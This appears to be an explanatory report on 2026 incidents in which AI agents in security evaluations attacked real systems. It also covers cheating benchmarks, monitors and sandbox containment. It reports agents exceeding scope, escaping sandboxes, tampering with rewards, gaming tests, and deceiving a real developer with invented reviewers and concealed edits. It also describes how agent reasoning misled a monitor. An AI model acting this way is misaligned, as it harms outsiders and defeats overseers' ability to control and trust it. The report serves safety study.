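The researchers paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had dropped to about 15%, even though Mythos 5 had seen more signs that it was on the real internet. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% when they did not.

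Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found faint signs of doubts that the model had not written down. The company treats these results as inconclusive because the tools it used can produce false explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

### Recklessness

The second fault, recklessness, is a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. To test for it, the researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it committed to publishing the software and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. A model that had only misunderstood its situation would have gone ahead less often after seeing them.

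Mythos 5 abandoned the original route to publication in every replay where a tool result explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet. That is a useful limit, but such explicit notices are rare in real systems.

Opus 4.7 failed differently. It correctly treated the company as real but acted as if the exercise covered it. It raised doubts about its permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against the target in about 67% of replays, down from 69%. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of what was off limits would probably have prevented this attack.

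Such statements can become less effective as a run goes on. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two models they studied in depth.

The tests also made stopping difficult. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to quit. A fault in Anthropic's harness stopped it from quitting, and it tried seven more times. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the researchers replayed that moment and offered the model a way to end the task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. When they offered the same exit later, while the model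 was debating whether its internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. A working exit might therefore have prevented two of the four intrusions.

AI graders classified most of the results of these experiments, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. The replays also began partway through a run, so the model may have continued a pattern already in the record. Anthropic did not study the Opus 4.6 case in the same depth.

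METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. A separate METR review from October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

On Anthropic's evidence, the four intrusions were narrower than the one at Hugging Face. Each run involved a single agent working on its assigned task, and no agent tried to hide what it had done.

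### Relying on one layer of defence

On August 31, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When the configuration was wrong, the prompt contained no backup limits, nobody had verified that the environment was sealed, and no monitor could intervene during a run.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, though it had built them with those incidents in mind. A commentary called *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the human alert is the essential part, because "every attempt, even an unsuccessful one, is an alignment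 failure". Blocking protects the target's owner, but the developer still needs to find out why the model made the attempt.

The company also wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false, and it gave the models a reason to dismiss real systems as fake. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open.

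Scope statements should help models like Opus 4.7, which responded strongly to signs that it lacked permission. They may help less in long runs like those in these incidents, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours, because the effect of reminders on Mythos 5 weakened within a few turns. But those reminders came when the model was already close to a harmful action. A limit stated at the start might keep it from planning such an action at all.

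Testers also need to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere. This check alone would not have been enough for the internal research model or Opus 4.6, because their targets became unreachable after the run started. Those cases require monitoring during the run and a reliable way to stop it.

Security tests now run without internet access by default. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify this before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins. In its own recent evaluations, Anthropic found various configuration errors that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

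### Whether the existing safeguards would have helped

Anthropic tested several of its existing safeguards on the three incidents that it had studied in depth. The table shows the results.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 55% | 66% | 7% |
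| Offline monitor | Would have flagged it | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it |

The classifiers' perfect score is little evidence that they can recognise an attack on the wrong target. The instructions alone triggered them, because the task was to hack something, so they would have stopped the legitimate part of the test too. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with ExploitGym.

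Auto mode, the check in Claude Code, would probably have stopped two of the three. It denied few of the internal research model's actions, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow.

The offline monitor's failure is more worrying. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same flaw in the model had therefore undermined both its training and the monitor meant to catch failures of that training. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode.

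Removing the reasoning from what every monitor receives would cause other incidents to be missed. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model wrote about the harm it had done, which was not obvious from its actions alone. A developer could give the reasoning to one monitor and withhold it from another. Anthropic has added another monitor for incidents of this kind while it works on making the original one harder to mislead.

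### The spring freeze and the training left out

Anthropic had known for months that some of its reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks scored by software) rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which it tries to avoid.

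In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised in environments where a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second trained without these environments and also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between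 runs, so Anthropic released the second version.

The company now calls removing these environments a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with more environments of this type. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where higher scores are more severe, the original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra training averaged 2.8. Because the last two both started from the same checkpoint, this is fairly direct evidence that the missing training made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic gave up some safety because the safer model was less pleasant to use.

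### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic then tested what might have happened without its efforts to remove flawed environments. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that models had cheated in during past training, or that reviewers had found open to cheating.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Neither the original model nor the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly.

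In September, Anthropic published results from three simulated scenarios: a misconfigured security test whose only solution was out of scope, a coding task that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and a simplified version of the events at Hugging Face. It reported the specially trained model's rate only for the last.

| Model | Severe harm in the security test | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
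|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 after the 80 environments | – | – | 38% |

The difference between 0% and 38% for Opus 4.8 is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outside systems. It is consistent with Redwood Research's experiments and with OpenAI's account of what its own training rewarded.

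The experiment is much weaker evidence about what caused the four real intrusions, because it gave the model a concentrated dose of flawed training that no released model received. Mythos 5 attacked real systems but never the simulated Hugging Face, so a clean result in that scenario evidently doesn't rule out real attacks. Ordinary training also didn't seem to be reinforcing biased reasoning, since the share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% at the end.

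Anthropic suspects that reward hacking contributed to the incidents but has not found a single root cause. Another possible contributor, it says, is that models may learn to assume any unfamiliar setting is simulated, because most training environments are. In some flawed environments, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest actions on those grounds. For example, it used a colleague's payment card with the excuse that it was only in "a sandbox anyway".

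The newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the security test, but still caused severe harm in about a third of runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke them, so this rate doesn't estimate everyday behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly said that the situation was fake in some way, so Anthropic can't tell how often the same models would misjudge a real setting. In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model in all these tests, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often.

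### The October disclosure

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four further kinds of misconduct. Claude models had run commands on servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company said the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

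On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. In the tip, it claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation.

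Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, so the model arguably followed the rules as written. A person would have known not to invent evidence in a murder case without being told, and trained-in values are supposed to cover such cases when the rules don't. Haiku 4.5 was also the first Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail test.

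Oversight failed for longer. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts had included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, but it reported finding no other cases as serious as the four intrusions, which does not rule out less serious misconduct.

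The October cases also qualify Anthropic's statement a month earlier that the faults behind the intrusions were unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. A Korean forum's summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail arose during work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. These cases did far less harm than the earlier incidents, but the behaviour resembles the recklessness seen in them.

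According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of these cases, but it expects unclear tasks to come up every day in real use. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders from the tests but also makes the tests less like the work of customers' agents, which still use real websites.

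## Independent tests of rule-breaking by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, 2026

Most figures in the earlier cases came from the companies that built the models, but in the second half of 2026 two outside testers published their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Gray Swan, which had run the 2025 agent red-teaming competition with AISI, then published cheating rates for 20 models, from 0.8% to 62.8%. These results are good evidence that training limits some models much better than others, but they don't show how often customers' agents break rules.

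### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI tests models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were using seven models in late July to compare a new network with an existing one. They gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

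The instructions did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or avoid deceiving people. AISI had relied on alignment training to set these limits, explaining that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with that training.

In the 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

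Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible but can't fully explain them, because five of the seven models took no such action in 44 runs. Some of those models may have lacked the skill to try, and the faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others.

The unauthorised activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team started reading the agent's records within minutes, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

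This response was much faster than OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case, but nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs, so the agents had up to three days to act. The alert came only because one agent produced odd-looking traffic.

### The most serious run

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project that it mistook for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the model had wrongly identified two unconnected software developers as legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent harmful material to real people. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the model denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Willison reproduced a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

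Human review stopped the attack. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code, and the member of the public, who was suspicious of it, had opened it only in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but AISI found that no harm resulted. AISI acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being alert. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems.

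Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. Anthropic had found four intrusions in its own tests, one of them by Mythos 5, but no agent tried to hide what it had done. The AISI run shows that Mythos 5 will sometimes try to hide its actions.

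### Reasoning that was hard to read

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The records were mixed. A model's chain of thought would normally be the best evidence, but it is not always readable. Developers usually reward a model for its results and not for the clarity of its reasoning, so the text can drift from ordinary English without reducing the reward. After the incident, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, hoped that researchers would either learn to interpret models' internal activity better or find a way to make models reason in English.

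AISI's technical report gives some of the agent's reasoning only in summary. In one summary, the agent plans to time a message so that a comment from an invented reviewer would seem independent. That is strong evidence of planned deception, but it doesn't show whether the agent thought it was deceiving a real person or a character in an exercise. A summary can also leave out hesitations that would be needed to tell which it believed. The agent's messages and code were still enough to establish what it had done.

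OpenAI's staff had argued that a monitor should detect an agent planning to evade it, as long as the agent's reasoning stays informative. AISI had already found reasons to doubt that agents' reasoning does stay informative.

### Cheating in AISI's other tests

Days before the incident, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The tests allow hacking within set limits, and the study defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or that the rules forbid. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, put the number of models tested at five.

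An AI monitor read the full record of each run. AISI refined it to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums.

The models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning when it cheated. Other models considered the rules and broke them anyway. The Decoder described GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a forbidden action before carrying it out, and Claude Mythos Preview making exceptions for itself.

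Asking the models afterwards did not work well either, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. Developers therefore need a monitor that reads the models' actions, even when they can also read the models' reasoning.

Undetected cheating also makes a model look more capable than it is. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks on average when given no instruction about cheating, but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

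One of AISI's cases closely resembled the later July incident. A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed because those systems were well built. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding finer network controls, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

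### How precise 10 in 122 is

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but a sample of this size could easily come from a higher or lower true rate. The Wilson interval is a common way to estimate the range. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of runs, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies this to AISI's results.

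| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall figure describes no particular model. It would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6–17.8%.

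Experiments on groups of agents suggest that such links can matter a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat gave only limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. One agent's misconduct can therefore lead to several bad runs, while a sample in which the first agent happened to behave might contain very few.

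### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model attempts 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheats.

Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. This resembles the deletion at PocketOS more than cheating in an exam.

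| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because a model that cheated in one of five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

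Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It publishes the results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least check its averages.

### What could explain the spread

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone does not explain these results. One model's training tasks may reward shortcuts that another's do not. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating across the models it tested, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence. That conclusion fits Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments.

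Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and both Gemini 4 models in the table did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers may have improved their training, but a more capable model can also finish more tasks without cheating. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so models can't memorise them, but they can still detect that a situation looks artificial.

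Models may also interpret the same instructions differently. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's Astra a chess game meant to test its "ability", with a chess program available in its environment. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition requiring the moves to come from Astra's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 45%, but the change in instructions clearly made a large difference. The ambiguous wording may excuse using the program, but it is a weaker excuse for not disclosing it.

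The choice of tasks can matter just as much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. A cheating rate therefore describes a model's behavior on particular tasks under particular instructions.

### Open-ended runs and fixed scenarios

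In AISI's runs, agents did things that few testers would have thought to write into a scenario, such as inventing reviewers to put pressure on a stranger. This behavior could emerge because the agents had days to work and dealt with real people. But those people had not agreed to take part, and nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the internet changes and the agents left things behind on it.

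Gray Swan's scenarios put no strangers at risk, and they are much better for comparing models because every model gets the same tasks. But they can miss conduct that appears only in long runs or among groups of agents. Repeating each scenario makes the score more precise only for those 25 scenarios, and the models might rank differently on another 25.

Fixed scenarios can make cheating easier to count. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model could still find others.

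### What the rates mean for customers

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the argument that small cheats should be taken seriously because they predict worse conduct when more is at stake. In an experiment that gives this some support, Vaid found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

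How often customers see agents misbehave depends partly on how often their sessions resemble AISI's runs, so AISI's 8.2% is not a forecast for customers. Suppose one customer session in 10,000 were as difficult, long and loosely supervised as those runs. If agents misbehaved in 8.2% of those sessions and in no others, they would misbehave in about eight sessions per million, or between about five and 14 using the ends of the 95% interval. If such sessions were ten times as common, these figures would be ten times as high, so knowing how often customers create such conditions would help more than running the test again.

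Customers also have safeguards that AISI had switched off. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* points out that the public versions of these models would almost certainly refuse a request for similar attacks. Such refusals help against misuse, but nobody had requested the attacks in AISI's runs. A classifier or permission check that blocks the agent's own actions would be more relevant, and AISI's runs did not test one.

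Reports from ordinary use can't supply the missing rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user complaints about misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. The complaints suggest that customers encounter the problem, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many sessions went well and how many failures nobody reported. Developers have the records to work out the first number, but they would need monitoring to estimate the second.

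## Whether training and oversight can replace each other

Neither training nor oversight can fully replace the other at present. External barriers can't cover everything a useful agent has to do, and training has made misconduct rarer without ending it. Developers therefore use both, but the combination protects less than it seems to if a single mistake can defeat both. Training can also make misconduct harder to see, while monitoring can show developers what to correct in training.

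Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* traces the distinction between trained-in constraints and external oversight to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contrasted "motivation selection" (shaping what an AI wants to do) with "capability control" (restricting what it can do).

### The case for relying on oversight

Engineers can build and repair a barrier without knowing the model's goals. They can read a sandbox's configuration, attack the sandbox to see whether it holds, and fix any flaws they find. Nobody can yet inspect a trained-in constraint in this way. For this reason, Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. The first is training. In the second, Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, so that it doesn't depend on the training having worked.

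A barrier can also guard against several causes of harm at once. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter a sandbox. An agent inside the sandbox can't leak them, whether an attacker tricks it, a user asks for them or the model finds an unexpected route of its own. Training has to prepare the model for each of these situations and may miss one, as Anthropic's chat-based safety training missed email agents.

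Barriers also limit the damage when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the potential harm keeps growing as models become more capable and staff give them more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused to consider a year earlier, enough to take down an internal service. If training halves the chance of a failure while wider access triples the potential harm, the expected harm rises by half.

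These advantages last only as long as someone maintains the barrier. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open an unintended gap. It therefore recommends that companies test their defences continually.

Keeping an agent inside a boundary does not control what it does there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, but this works only where developers can state the limit that precisely.

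An external check can block the right action. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that he said worked 80% of the time despite auto mode. In a few runs, according to Willison, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had let the program start, blocked the command. Rehberger concluded that people should run such agents in a sandbox, which is a stronger external safeguard, and Willison agreed.

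### The case for relying on training

A trained-in constraint still applies where developers have forgotten to install a safeguard. Anthropic's unlogged agent and the Claude models in the company's supposedly offline security tests depended heavily on what they had learned in training.

Training may also matter more as agents get better at finding weaknesses. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if they have the same motives as the July agents, they will search hard for weaknesses in any new defence.

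The Hugging Face attack supports this argument in one respect. After one agent found working credentials, hundreds of others could use them. Every agent can exploit a flaw in a shared security control, whereas one agent's lapse in judgement does not necessarily spread to the others. However, copies of a model may make the same mistake because they share the same training, and lapses can also spread, as when the July agents persuaded each other to continue.

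*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* argues that overseeing superintelligent agents, which are AI systems far more capable than people, would probably require superhuman AI work. Developers would then need some AI they could trust, and the essay calls relying on untrusted AI for this "extremely dicey". A milder version of the problem already exists, because most of the classifiers, monitors and action reviewers in the earlier cases are trained models, so poor training could weaken the oversight as well as the agent.

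Training also depends on oversight, because it requires a judgement about which behaviour is good. Shah and colleagues therefore begin their training plan with "amplified oversight", which improves people's ability to judge an AI system's work, partly with help from AI. If the graders can't recognise cheating, training may reward it, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cotra proposes a new science of how to keep models from wanting to cheat, and minimum standards that apply equally to every company. She does not suggest giving up on barriers. Her proposals would take time, and companies are running capable agents now, so the immediate disagreement is over how much protection a well-built sandbox can provide.

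### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, assesses other people's arguments on this question and criticizes OpenAI's security work over the summer. After the package service crashed in July, the company rebuilt it without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. In late September, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its sandboxes, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

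The security researcher Thomas Ptacek disagrees that such incidents show exceptional ability. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said that an openly available model from 2025 could escape a sandbox and break into most networks if someone built it a suitable harness. On this view, the July escape surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure than they were.

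If Ptacek is right, the incident is weaker evidence for Cotra's "losing battle", because OpenAI lost to an attack that better engineering might have stopped. The unpatched flaw fits that reading. But the agents also used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the package service's developer knew about. A company can't patch a flaw before someone finds it, so it can only design the system to keep one unknown flaw from exposing everything else.

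Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits on its test of a virtual machine, a common type of sandbox that uses software to imitate a separate computer. The tester had expected GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape, and its frequent success "removed all doubt". The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many places to attack, and that even a feature as harmless as a display adds more. This is evidence against trusting a standard virtual machine to contain an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent could also escape a stripped-down one with separate network controls, which is closer to what OpenAI has since built.

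OpenAI's reading of the July attack has also changed. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Anthropic similarly attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models. These explanations are compatible with Ptacek's, since the agents' training helps explain why they tried to get out of the sandbox, and the sandbox's weakness explains how they succeeded.

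Green points out that even sound sandboxes would not stop agents from influencing one another through messages. OpenAI's agents did so through their message board despite running in separate sandboxes. Personal assistants could do the same through email, chat and shared documents. A harmful message could persuade each assistant that read it to pass it on, and so spread like a computer worm. Each assistant would only be doing its job of reading and sending messages. When Green wrote, nobody had seen such a worm outside experiments.

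How far a sandbox can replace training depends on the task. If a test needs nothing from outside the sandbox, a developer can cut every connection and rely heavily on it. But an assistant that answers email must stay connected, and a sandbox provides no way to tell which incoming messages the assistant should follow.

### What training adds when a sandbox fails

In November 2026, Anthropic published a test of what its models do when they can escape a sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside each sandbox that would help them finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, gives more detail on the design. Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait was a file, a credential or a simulated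 internet service. Some prompts stressed urgency or told the model to search, but none asked it to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to. A stronger outer sandbox protected real systems, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

The researchers distinguished reaching outside the sandbox from misaligned use, in which the model used what it found there without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8% of tests for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, as Loupia (2026) also reported in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

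That is at least a sixteenfold improvement on Mythos 5, even without production safeguards. But the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and went on to misaligned use in only about 2% to 8% of those cases. Training had apparently taught them more about leaving other people's things alone than about staying inside the sandbox. A developer who wants an agent to stay inside would still need a sound sandbox.

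Anthropic isn't certain what caused the improvement. It suspects that new training examples and reinforcement learning tasks about respecting boundaries contributed.

The researchers then added a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. When they combined the prompt with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

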